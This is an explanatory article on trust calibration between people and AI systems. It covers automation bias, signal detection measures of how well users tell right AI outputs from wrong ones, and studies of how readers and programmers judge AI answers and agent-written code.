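# Trust calibration: judging whether AI output is correct, and the limits of that vigilance

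## What trust calibration is and what its critics say

Trust calibration is the attempt to match people's trust in an AI system, and their reliance on it, to how reliable the system is. The term also refers to a way of working with AI in which a person judges whether each output is reliable enough, then accepts or overrides it. The idea began in research on autopilots and factory controllers, decades before chatbots.

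In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, a study of explainable AI (XAI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 lay people in the UK photographs of 15 skin lesions each, along with an AI model's assessment of every lesion. One lesion had a melanoma score of 98 out of 100, and a heat map of the areas that most influenced the prediction overlapped 90% with the outline a human expert had drawn. Both measures pointed to a confident prediction of melanoma, but the screen also showed a reliability score of 11 out of 100. This score reflects how closely an image resembles the ones the model learned from.

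Someone who believes the 98 books an urgent appointment, but someone who notices the 11 and decides that the 98 means very little may still book one, because a wasted visit does far less harm than a missed cancer. Ventura and colleagues asked their participants only to rate each prediction, whereas people who use a phone app to check their own mole also have to decide what to do about the result.

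### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In everyday speech, people often use "trust", "trustworthiness" and "reliance" interchangeably. The usual starting point for distinguishing them is Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which AI researchers still use. *Trust in automation* defines trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent (another person or a machine) will help them reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Trustworthiness is how reliable the system actually is for the task at hand. Reliance is what the person does, such as accepting an output, checking it or overriding it. Overreliance means accepting wrong outputs, and underreliance means rejecting correct ones.

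Lee and See used a model from social psychology to connect trust, which is an attitude, with reliance, which is a behaviour. In this model, beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Often they don't allow it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but run out of time to switch it on or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Reliance also depends on self-confidence. A writer who trusts a spell-checker but trusts their own spelling more will ignore it.

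People also use systems they say they distrust. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 US adults, in which 51% used AI tools for research but only 21% trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. So at least 30% of adults (51% minus 21%) use AI for research without usually trusting its information.

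Software developers seem to show a similar pattern. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. According to TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*, 65.9% of respondents use AI assistants or agents. Yet only 6.6% trust AI with important decisions, and nearly half trust it when they can verify its work, according to ITmedia's Japanese report on the survey, *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」*. The last answer describes trust calibration in practice fairly well, but it barely counts as trust under Lee and See's definition, because a person who has verified an output no longer faces much uncertainty.

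Using a tool doesn't always mean relying on it. A researcher who checks every claim an AI makes can use it constantly and hardly rely on it, so these surveys can't show overreliance. Experiments come closer to showing it. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies and concluded that when people report less trust in an AI, their reliance does not always fall to match. The evidence is thin because, by the review's own tabulation, only one of the six, an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately introduced AI errors and then observed behaviour. In that experiment, reported trust dropped modestly and reliance dropped less.

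Ordinary users may not make these distinctions. Participants in the skin-lesion study separately rated their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, but Ventura and colleagues found that they had trouble telling the three apart. So a person who reports high trust in a questionnaire may only mean that the AI seems accurate, which doesn't show whether they would act on what it tells them.

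### From autopilots to AI answers

The aim of matching trust to capability goes back to Muir's 1987 work on trust between people and machines. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes calibrated trust as trust that corresponds exactly to what the system can do and how it actually performs. On this view, raising trust is not good in itself, and a designer who persuades people to trust a flawed system makes them worse off.

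Ten years later Parasuraman and Riley named the ways the match can fail. Misuse is overreliance, in which operators stop monitoring properly or let the machine's suggestion bias their decision. Disuse is the neglect of automation that could have helped, often because of false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's trigger without considering how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault occurs in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also goes off in 1% of healthy checks. In 100,000 checks, it catches 99 of the 100 faults and goes off wrongly in about 999 of the 99,900 healthy checks, so fewer than one alarm in ten is real. Operators who learn to ignore this alarm are responding sensibly to their experience, but they will also ignore it when the fault is real.

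Parasuraman and Riley also described the abuse of automation, in which designers and managers automate functions without regard for the effect on human performance. The operator is left with whatever tasks have not been automated.

Lee and See's examples show that poorly calibrated trust can have serious consequences. When the cruise ship Royal Majesty's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

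A single scale from too little trust to too much is incomplete, so Lee and See added two measures, resolution and specificity. They define calibration as the match between trust and capability. Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. It is poor if a system's accuracy ranges from 50% to 99% across tasks but a user's trust hardly changes. Trust has high functional specificity if it differs between particular functions of a system, and high temporal specificity if it follows changes in the system's capability from moment to moment.

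The additions matter because trust can be perfectly calibrated on average and still be useless for deciding whether to accept a particular answer. For example, an assistant might be right 95% of the time about grammar and 55% of the time about tax law, and its user might ask about both equally often. A user who believes it is right 75% of the time on every question has the correct average, but will be too suspicious of its grammar answers and too trusting of its tax answers. Borg (2024), in *Trust Calibration in IDEs*, makes a similar point about AI tools that restructure code inside a programmer's editor (an IDE). These tools repair some kinds of bad code better than others, and developers may need help learning which.

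The older research mostly treated reliance as one decision, whether to leave the automation on or take over, and Lee and See admitted that this was a simplification even for the machines of their day. People using a language model have to decide whether to rely on each answer, on almost any subject. Fike and colleagues point out that much of the founding work assumed structured tasks and fairly stable feedback, which people who take advice from AI often lack. These people therefore need more specificity in their trust than a mill operator did, and get less help developing it.

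### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other information, even when the other information is correct. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something important because the system did not flag it. For example, accepting a spell-checker's wrong correction is an error of commission, while overlooking a misspelled word because the spell-checker did not underline it is an error of omission.

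People who know better still make errors of commission. Researchers gave a group of pilots a false automated alert to shut down an engine, and all of them shut it down. Yet in an interview, the same pilots insisted that they would not do this and would reduce the engine's power to idle instead. Predicting how much they would rely on the alerts from how much they said they trusted them would have given a badly wrong answer.

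Omissions are harder to catch than false statements when judging an AI's output. If an AI summarizes a contract, a reader can question a false sentence because it is on the page. But if the summary leaves out a penalty clause, every sentence in it may be true, and the reader can find the omission only by checking the contract, which is the work they wanted the summary to save.

### The case against vigilance

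Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), in *Material for Thought*, argue that, at least in creative work, judging correctness is the wrong use of human effort. The two are computer scientists at Aarhus University in Denmark, and their criticism of trust calibration comes down to four claims:

1. The usual approach casts AI as an adviser and the human as a judge of its output, which leaves little room for the human as a creator.
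2. It relies almost entirely on what the philosopher Donald Schön called reflection-on-action, stepping back to evaluate something after the fact, and neglects reflection-in-action, in which thinking and doing happen together.
3. The vigilance it demands scales poorly.
4. That vigilance transfers little to future tasks.

The picture of the human as judge fairly describes the research, since studies of explanations and confidence scores typically ask whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Andersson and Elmqvist add that the results have been disappointing. They rely on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses came in tasks where people chose among options, while tasks where they created something showed gains. Andersson and Elmqvist's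 argument depends heavily on that contrast, but only about 10% of the configurations in the meta-analysis involved creation. The poor average on decisions also doesn't show whether judging is the wrong job for a person or whether the experiments gave people poor means of doing it.

The criticism that trust calibration only looks backwards applies more to a common kind of interface, one that presents finished answers, than to the theory. A person who accepts or rejects a finished answer is evaluating it after the fact. But if calibration includes what Lee and See call temporal specificity, which is about adjusting trust as the situation changes, an operator can also do it while watching a controller work.

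Andersson and Elmqvist write that trust calibration is "a form of vigilance that scales poorly and transfers little to future tasks". They cite nothing for either claim and do not explain what scaling poorly means. It could mean that the work of checking grows with every output, or that people check less well the longer they go on. Adding reviewers would help with the first problem but would not by itself make a tired reviewer more alert.

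Andersson and Elmqvist do give a reason for their claim about transfer. They argue that evaluating an output develops discernment about that output, whereas setting the conditions in which a system works develops judgement about the kind of system it is. A defender of vigilance can reply that nobody checks outputs in isolation. Someone who has caught an assistant inventing tax rules five times has learned something about the assistant, and this is the functional specificity that Lee and See wanted operators to have. Andersson and Elmqvist offer no data on whether such lessons still apply when the task or the model changes.

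The paper is a five-page workshop paper for CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, so one would not expect it to contain much data. It advocates an alternative, treating AI as a material to shape, and illustrates it with Loom, a creative-writing tool in which the user sets up AI characters, watches them talk and introduces new events. It reports no user study of Loom and no comparison with people who spend the same time checking AI output.

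They also limit that alternative to work where the goal is to explore possibilities and no single output is correct. A mole either is or isn't a melanoma, so the person looking at the 98 and the 11 still has to judge. But they don't limit their remarks about scale and transfer in the same way. If vigilance does scale poorly and teach little, that is a bigger problem for diagnosing skin lesions than for writing short stories, because a diagnosis always has to be checked for correctness.

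## How to tell whether someone's reliance is calibrated

Showing that vigilance scales poorly or transfers little requires a way to measure how well a person judges AI output. Comparing how often someone accepts an AI's outputs with how often the AI is right is not enough. If the AI is right 80% of the time, someone who accepts 80% of its outputs at random can look perfectly calibrated.

### Matching an average and telling cases apart

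Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Users A and B would each get 60% right alone. When they reject one of the AI's answers, they give their own, which is right 60% of the time no matter which answers they reject. Both accept 80 answers, so their acceptance rate equals the AI's accuracy.

User A picks the 80 at random, so 64 of them are right and 16 are wrong. A answers the other 20 questions and gets 12 right, for a final score of 76. A would have scored 80 by accepting everything. User B spots most of the AI's errors and accepts 76 right outputs and 4 wrong ones. B also gets 12 of the other 20 questions right, for a final score of 88.

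Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people pick out a signal from noise, provides separate measures of how well a user tells right outputs from wrong ones and how readily they reject outputs. Each output gives the user some impression of how sound it is. Right outputs usually seem sounder than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the groups, measured in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the level of apparent soundness below which the user rejects an output, so it reflects how much doubt they need before rejecting it.

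Both numbers come from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of right outputs that the user accepts, and the false alarm rate, FA, is the share of wrong outputs that the user accepts. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the standard formulas, where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(FA))

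| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 64 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| False alarm rate | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| d′ | 0 | 2.49 |
| c | −0.84 | −0.40 |
| Final score | 76 | 88 |

User A accepts right and wrong outputs at the same rate, so A's d′ is zero. For User B, z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.20) is −0.842, which gives a d′ of 2.49. The negative values of c mean that both users lean towards accepting.

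A criterion can move while discrimination stays the same. Suppose User B becomes more suspicious after a bad experience, and c rises from −0.40 to +0.40. B now accepts only 1 wrong output, but also only 64 right ones. B answers the 35 rejected questions alone and gets 21 right, so the total score falls to 85. B does worse despite accepting fewer errors because B's own answers are less reliable than many of the outputs B now rejects. Someone who is right 60% of the time should accept any output that is more than 60% likely to be right, and B's original criterion was almost exactly at that threshold.

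The best criterion changes if rejected questions go to a better source. If an infallible specialist answered every rejected question, the stricter B would score 99 and the original B 96. This is why a person with a suspicious mole can sensibly reject an AI's reassurance on slight doubt. The best criterion also depends on how rare the errors are.

User A has a different problem. A can't tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, so A should accept all of them rather than try to match the AI's accuracy rate. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prove a general version of this for yes-or-no decisions. If an AI does better than chance, a person who can't tell its right recommendations from its wrong ones will never beat it on average. They also show that an acceptance rate reveals little about the accuracy of the final decisions. When an AI is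 right 70% of the time and a person follows 70% of its recommendations, the final accuracy can be anything from 40% to 100%, depending on which ones the person follows.

Final accuracy can also mislead. In another of Schoeffer and colleagues' examples, a person follows a random half of the same AI's recommendations and gets 50% of decisions right. One kind of help makes them follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. Another makes them follow 90% and override only recommendations they should have followed. Both raise accuracy to 60%, but only the first improves the person's judgement.

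In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance, meaning following correct advice and overriding incorrect advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode 40.0% of incorrect advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference easily explained by chance. The gain came from cases where the AI was right, and there was no sign that participants had got better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

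### Measuring what the advice changed

In practice it is hard to see when a person has relied on an AI. If they would have given the same answer anyway, their agreement with it shows nothing. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by asking people to answer first, then showing them the advice and letting them revise. They leave out the cases where the first answer and the advice agree, and calculate two rates from the rest:

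- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was correct, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the first answer was correct and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

A perfect judge would score 100% on both RAIR and RSR. In the 100-case example, if the users' mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, each user starts out wrong in 32 cases where the AI is right, and right in 12 cases where the AI is wrong. User A has a RAIR of 80% and an RSR of 20%, while User B has a RAIR of 95% and an RSR of 80%.

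These rates also show whether a pair will beat the AI alone, which happens when the person keeps a correct answer against wrong advice more often than they reject correct advice. User A keeps 20% of 12 correct answers, or 2.4 on average, and rejects 20% of 32 pieces of correct advice, or 6.4, so the pair scores 4 points below the AI. User B keeps 9.6 and rejects 1.6, so that pair scores 8 points above it. Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only for pairs that outperform both the person alone and the AI alone.

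Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people who had to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, selected so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict had a RAIR of 29.59% and an RSR of 71.87%. The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

The two rates together suggest otherwise. Participants accepted about 30% of the correct advice and 28% of the wrong advice, a d′ of roughly 0.04. They mostly stuck to their first answer whether the advice was good or bad. Other participants also saw the words that had most influenced the AI. Their RAIR was higher, at 38.87%, and their RSR was about the same, at 69.45%, which gives a d′ of about 0.23, still very low. Both d′ values are approximate because they come from group averages. The task was also hard, since people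 are only slightly better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews.

Asking people for a first answer can change the behaviour under study, because they may cling to an answer they have just committed to. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this lowered RAIR in their experiment. People also rarely write down an answer before they ask a chatbot a question. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a method for experiments that never collected first answers. The method compares people who received advice with a control group who judged the same cases without it, and treats the shift towards the AI's answer as acceptance. However, it can't show which individuals are good at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

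### Separating two kinds of loss

It is hard to say whether User A relies on the AI too much or too little. A does better than A would alone but worse than the AI, which suggests that A should follow the AI more. But A also accepted 16 wrong outputs, which most researchers would count as overreliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition produces such contradictions because it mixes up how often people follow an AI with how well they choose when to follow it.

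One method starts with a person's reliance level, which is how often they side with the AI when the two disagree. It compares the person's score with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. It then calculates what the ideal decision-maker would score if they had to side with the AI exactly as often as the person does. The gap between the two ideal scores is the reliance loss, the score lost by following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the restricted ideal score and the person's actual score is the discrimination loss, the score lost by following the AI in the wrong cases.

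In the 100-case example, a user who always knew whose answer to take would score 92, missing only the 8 questions that both the user and the AI get wrong. If the user and the AI make the same mistake on those 8, they disagree in 44 cases, and the ideal user sides with the AI in 32 of them, or 73%. User A sides with the AI in 80% of disagreements. The best possible score at that rate is 88.8, so A loses 3.2 points to overreliance. A actually scores 76, and the other 12.8 points are discrimination loss. User B loses 0.8 points to overreliance and 3.2 to poor discrimination. To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues then divide each loss by the most that the pair could gain over the better of the AI or the person alone, which is 12 points here.

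Guo and colleagues found much the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, as the original researchers had reported, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions, so telling participants to trust the AI less would not have addressed the main problem.

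They also reanalysed an earlier hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan, in which the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from consulting the human answer. Participants in such an experiment can hardly beat the AI, however well they judge, so failing to beat it is weak evidence against vigilance.

This method's weak point is its ideal decision-maker. Guo and colleagues' main estimates assume it knows the outcome of every case in the data, so the method can penalize people for missing errors that nobody could have spotted. The researchers repeated the analysis with a more cautious estimate, which groups similar cases together, and reached the same conclusions.

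### Why trust questionnaires disagree with behaviour

Users A and B both accept 80% of the AI's output, so they might well give the same answer on a questionnaire about how much they trust it. A single rating of the whole system can't measure discrimination, which is how differently a person treats one output from another.

The hotel-review experiment shows that trust ratings can miss differences in how people use advice. Participants who saw explanations accepted about nine percentage points more of the correct advice than the other group, yet their average trust rating was nearly the same, at 4.40 out of 7 against 4.45. Trust was still somewhat related to behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues found that participants who gave higher trust ratings accepted more of the correct advice but also rejected less of the wrong advice, which looks more like a general readiness to accept advice than an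 ability to tell correct advice from wrong.

Scores on questionnaires about a system as a whole may also depend very little on how well it performs. In the skin-lesion study, Ventura and colleagues assigned each participant one of five sets of 15 cases, and the AI did better on some sets than on others. Differences between the sets explained 6.4% of the variation in participants' case-by-case trust ratings, but only 0.2% of the variation in their scores on a 30-item trust questionnaire they filled in afterwards.

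People can also rely on an AI for reasons unrelated to trust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) doubted AI's competence, citing invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. They still relied heavily on it, and less on human experts, whom they trusted more, because social barriers made the experts harder to approach.

Trust ratings still have some use. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they were more willing to rely on an AI followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. The choice of questions also matters. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several dimensions of trust in a conversational AI, and only trust in its competence predicted whether people relied on it. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026),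 a review of ways to measure skill with generative AI, reports that a three-item trust scale predicts people's intention to rely on a system, but cautions that a high or low score can't establish good judgement on its own.

### A field without an agreed measure

Researchers have moved towards measuring behaviour, but they haven't agreed on how. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found 22 experiments since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Ten took what the survey calls the traditional view, which looks only at whether the final decision follows correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The other two took what it calls the dominance view and looked at whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed the decision.

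The same behaviour can get a different label under each view. Suppose a person's first answer is wrong, the AI makes the same mistake, and the person keeps the answer. On the traditional view this is overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues exclude the case because the AI didn't change the person's answer. On the dominance view it is "detrimental reliance". Two studies could therefore report different rates of overreliance from identical decisions.

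The 22 experiments also have little in common with everyday use of AI. Twenty tested novices, mostly crowd workers. Twenty used the two-step design, in which people answer before they see the advice, and seven simulated the AI. Most tasks had a fixed correct answer that people could accept or reject, whereas someone using a language model may keep half of a draft and rewrite the rest. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers had hardly explored measures for generative AI or studied how reliance changes as a person keeps using a system.

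A system that tries to calibrate its users' trust as they work can get the measurement badly wrong. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot testbed that estimates how much a person trusts the chatbot and how trustworthy the chatbot is, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimates differ by more than a threshold, between 0.06 and 0.08 depending on the task, the testbed reports over-trust or under-trust and displays a message. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, and it reported under-trust at the start of all fifteen sessions, before anyone had begun chatting.

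The participants were not especially distrustful, rating their intention to trust the chatbot at 5.021 out of 7 on average. But the testbed's starting figure for trustworthiness was 0.925, taken from the underlying model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models. Its starting figure for human trust came from a questionnaire and averaged 0.658. To be classed as well calibrated at the start of a session, a participant would have needed to average above 6 out of 7 across the whole questionnaire. The scoring also wrongly counted greater worry about privacy and risk as greater trust.

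Ding and colleagues recognised that their testbed had itself imposed the state it reported. An exam score and a questionnaire average measure different things, so subtracting one from the other means little, even when both run from 0 to 1. The mistake could have practical consequences, because the message for under-trust told people that the system generally performs well and that they could rely on it, while the researchers were deliberately inserting flaws into some of the chatbot's answers.

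Better scales would remove the false alarm at the start, but a gap of zero between the two overall scores could still describe either User A or User B. Ding and colleagues propose that the next version track the evidence behind each score. It should also start from evidence about the task at hand, or report no calibration state until it has enough.

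## What people go on when they judge an output

Scores such as d′ measure how well a person tells right outputs from wrong ones, but not how they do it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long they have to appeal against a parking fine. It answers "28 days", followed by a paragraph of reasons and a link to the council's website. The reader forms a first impression from the answer's clear writing, certain tone, detail and cited source. They may also notice that it conflicts with something they already believe, perhaps because a friend once had only 14 days. Finally, they can check it against an outside source by opening the link or phoning the council.

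As people read an answer, they notice with almost no effort whether it is well written and whether it contradicts what they know. Checking it against an outside source takes time, so most people need a reason to start. A wrong answer that reads well and contradicts nothing they know gives them no reason to check.

### Epistemic vigilance

People had to deal with unreliable informants long before computers. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others, which they call epistemic vigilance. They say this vigilance is the opposite of blind trust, and that ordinary trust depends on it. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people trust strangers not to walk into them but still casually watch where everyone is heading, and pay more attention when someone looks distracted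 or aggressive.

Some of this vigilance concerns the source. A reliable informant has to be competent, which means having true information on the topic, and benevolent, which means intending to share it. Judging both for every topic and occasion takes a lot of thought, so people often rely on a general impression of how trustworthy someone seems.

Vigilance also applies to the content of a statement. To understand it, a listener has to recall related beliefs, which makes contradictions easy to notice. How the listener responds to a contradiction depends on how much they trust the source and how firmly they hold the belief. If a drunk in the street reports a white elephant around the corner, the listener dismisses it. If a man who looks about 22 says he is 29, the listener corrects their guess. But if a trusted friend says the man must be over 30, the listener has to give up either their own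 estimate or some of their confidence in the friend, and it isn't obvious which.

Some psychologists doubt that people are this watchful. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed participants made-up facts about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then told them whether each was true or false. Participants who were distracted while being told later tended to remember false statements as true, as if they had accepted everything first and corrected it only when they had attention to spare. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care whether the statements were true. When other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. If Sperber and colleagues are right, people check what they hear when an error would matter to them. Someone skimming an AI summary of a meeting they have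 little interest in may therefore accept false statements, as Gilbert's participants did.

Surface cues carry some information when people judge what others say. A person who can talk fluently and in detail about tax law has usually spent time on it, and someone who often misleads others loses their reputation. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues that speakers are honest largely because listeners scrutinize what they say. But the cues are imperfect, and even trained people are poor at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour.

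Fluent AI text further weakens the cues people use to judge an output. A language model can write a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one, and it can invent a citation as easily as it can give a real one. Kubsch (2026) says in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* that such prose reads as trustworthy whether or not it is. AI companies have reputations to lose, but a company's reputation depends on millions of answers and doesn't make a particular wrong one sound less certain. Checking the content against background knowledge still works, but people often ask an AI about things they don't know well enough to check.

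### How much readers can tell from the text

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can judge an answer from its wording alone. In their first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Two groups saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM2, and a third saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o.

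The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, the probability each model assigned to its own answer, which participants never saw. They measured discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The three models' internal confidence scored 0.75, 0.75 and 0.78, while participants' estimates scored 0.59, 0.60 and 0.59. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, these AUCs correspond to a d′ of about 1 for the models and a little over 0.3 for the participants. Participants also tended to overestimate how accurate the models were.

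So the models held useful information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it reached the reader. In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied how sure each explanation sounded and how long it was. People gave answers higher ratings when the explanation sounded surer or was longer. The extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, as their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". One possible reason models write persuasive explanations is that developers train them on people's preferences, and people prefer long, detailed answers.

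Participants got better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. But they still didn't answer the exam questions more accurately, because when they doubted the model's answer, they rarely had a better one.

These were older models, right on only 50% to 63% of the chosen questions. Newer models' internal confidence is also far from a perfect guide to whether their answers are right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results on realistic factual questions and finds AUC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In one of its examples, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also withhold more than half of the right ones. Even a reader with full access to the model's confidence would therefore accept many errors or reject many good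 answers.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Steyvers and colleagues' participants could consult only the text. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave people a way to check. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 cases, and participants accepted nine of those wrong answers. Their average confidence in the nine was 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 for the right answers they accepted.

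In the main experiment, 308 people answered eight yes-or-no style questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three sources.

| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
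| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The d′ values are again approximate, and the negative ones mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues had picked surprising facts that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible. On such questions, people who judge an answer by how well it fits what they already believe will do worse than chance.

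Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made people slightly better at telling the two apart, raising acceptance of right answers and lowering acceptance of wrong ones. However, 189 of the 308 people never opened a link. When people did open one, they overcame a wrong answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they didn't, though the people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The sources were real and mostly accurate, but people who opened them still usually went along with the wrong answer.

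A link can also work as a surface cue. When a wrong answer had no explanation, adding sources raised people's average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although most people hadn't read the sources.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers were self-contradictory. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but its own figures, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People still accepted 69.7% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83.3% of the consistent wrong ones. The contradictions helped people reject wrong answers, though with only three examples, some of the difference could come from the questions themselves. If newer models' explanations contain fewer contradictions, readers will have fewer of these clues.

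People with relevant skill have this problem too. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result. In one example, a function reports whether any two numbers in a list are close together. The AI's assertion compares only numbers with different values, so it wrongly raises an error when the list contains the same number twice.

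The programmers correctly judged 74% of the right assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. This corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6 and a bias towards accepting assertions. In a follow-up study, ten programmers often compared each part of an assertion with the function's written description. This catches a missing requirement fairly well, but an assertion can include every requirement and still get the logic wrong.

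### Silent errors

A silent error is a wrong output that gives no visible sign of failure, such as code that runs and passes its tests but contains a mistake only a closer look would reveal. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how people cope with silent errors when an AI agent does a whole job and hands back the finished work.

The study began with interviews of 12 regular users of generative AI. They checked its output less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry and when the AI had been doing well. Some did this on purpose, while others realised only after something had gone wrong. One said that finding a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". A long exchange with the AI didn't prove that the user was paying attention, because it could consist mostly of "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever hadn't worked.

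The researchers then gave 36 Python programmers six short tasks each, such as merging overlapping class times or totalling a customer's charges. A coding agent wrote each solution, which the programmers could read, edit and try on their own examples. They could also question the agent. They could hand in a solution only after it passed automatic checks, and the researchers warned them in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

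The agent's code was correct for two of the six tasks, and for two it contained a silent error that passed the checks. For the other two, the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. The silent errors therefore took much more judgement to catch than the visible failures, and the programmers fixed only 28 of 71 (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the error (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

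The errors varied greatly in difficulty. In the billing task, where the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, 9 of 12 programmers fixed the error. Only 1 of 12 fixed the class-times task, where the code merged classes that were merely back to back. Average confidence was 4.50 in the billing task and 4.08 in the class-times task. The 39% therefore depends as much on the errors the researchers chose as on programmers in general.

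Few of the misses came from not checking at all. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far the programmers got in each of the 71 cases:

| Stage reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Programmers fixed two more errors without a task-specific check. They most often fell short by running only checks that weren't specific to the task. In 23 cases, they only did things like rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own work. These checks wouldn't necessarily reveal the billing error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. To think of that test, a person has to ask how this particular program might fail. In five cases, programmers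 produced output that exposed the error and still didn't recognise it.

### Feeling vigilant and being vigilant

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish how carefully people think they checked, what they visibly did, and whether they dealt with the error. Programmers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had dealt with the error. In the first round of three tasks, it averaged 4.30 when they fixed a silent error and 4.12 when they missed it.

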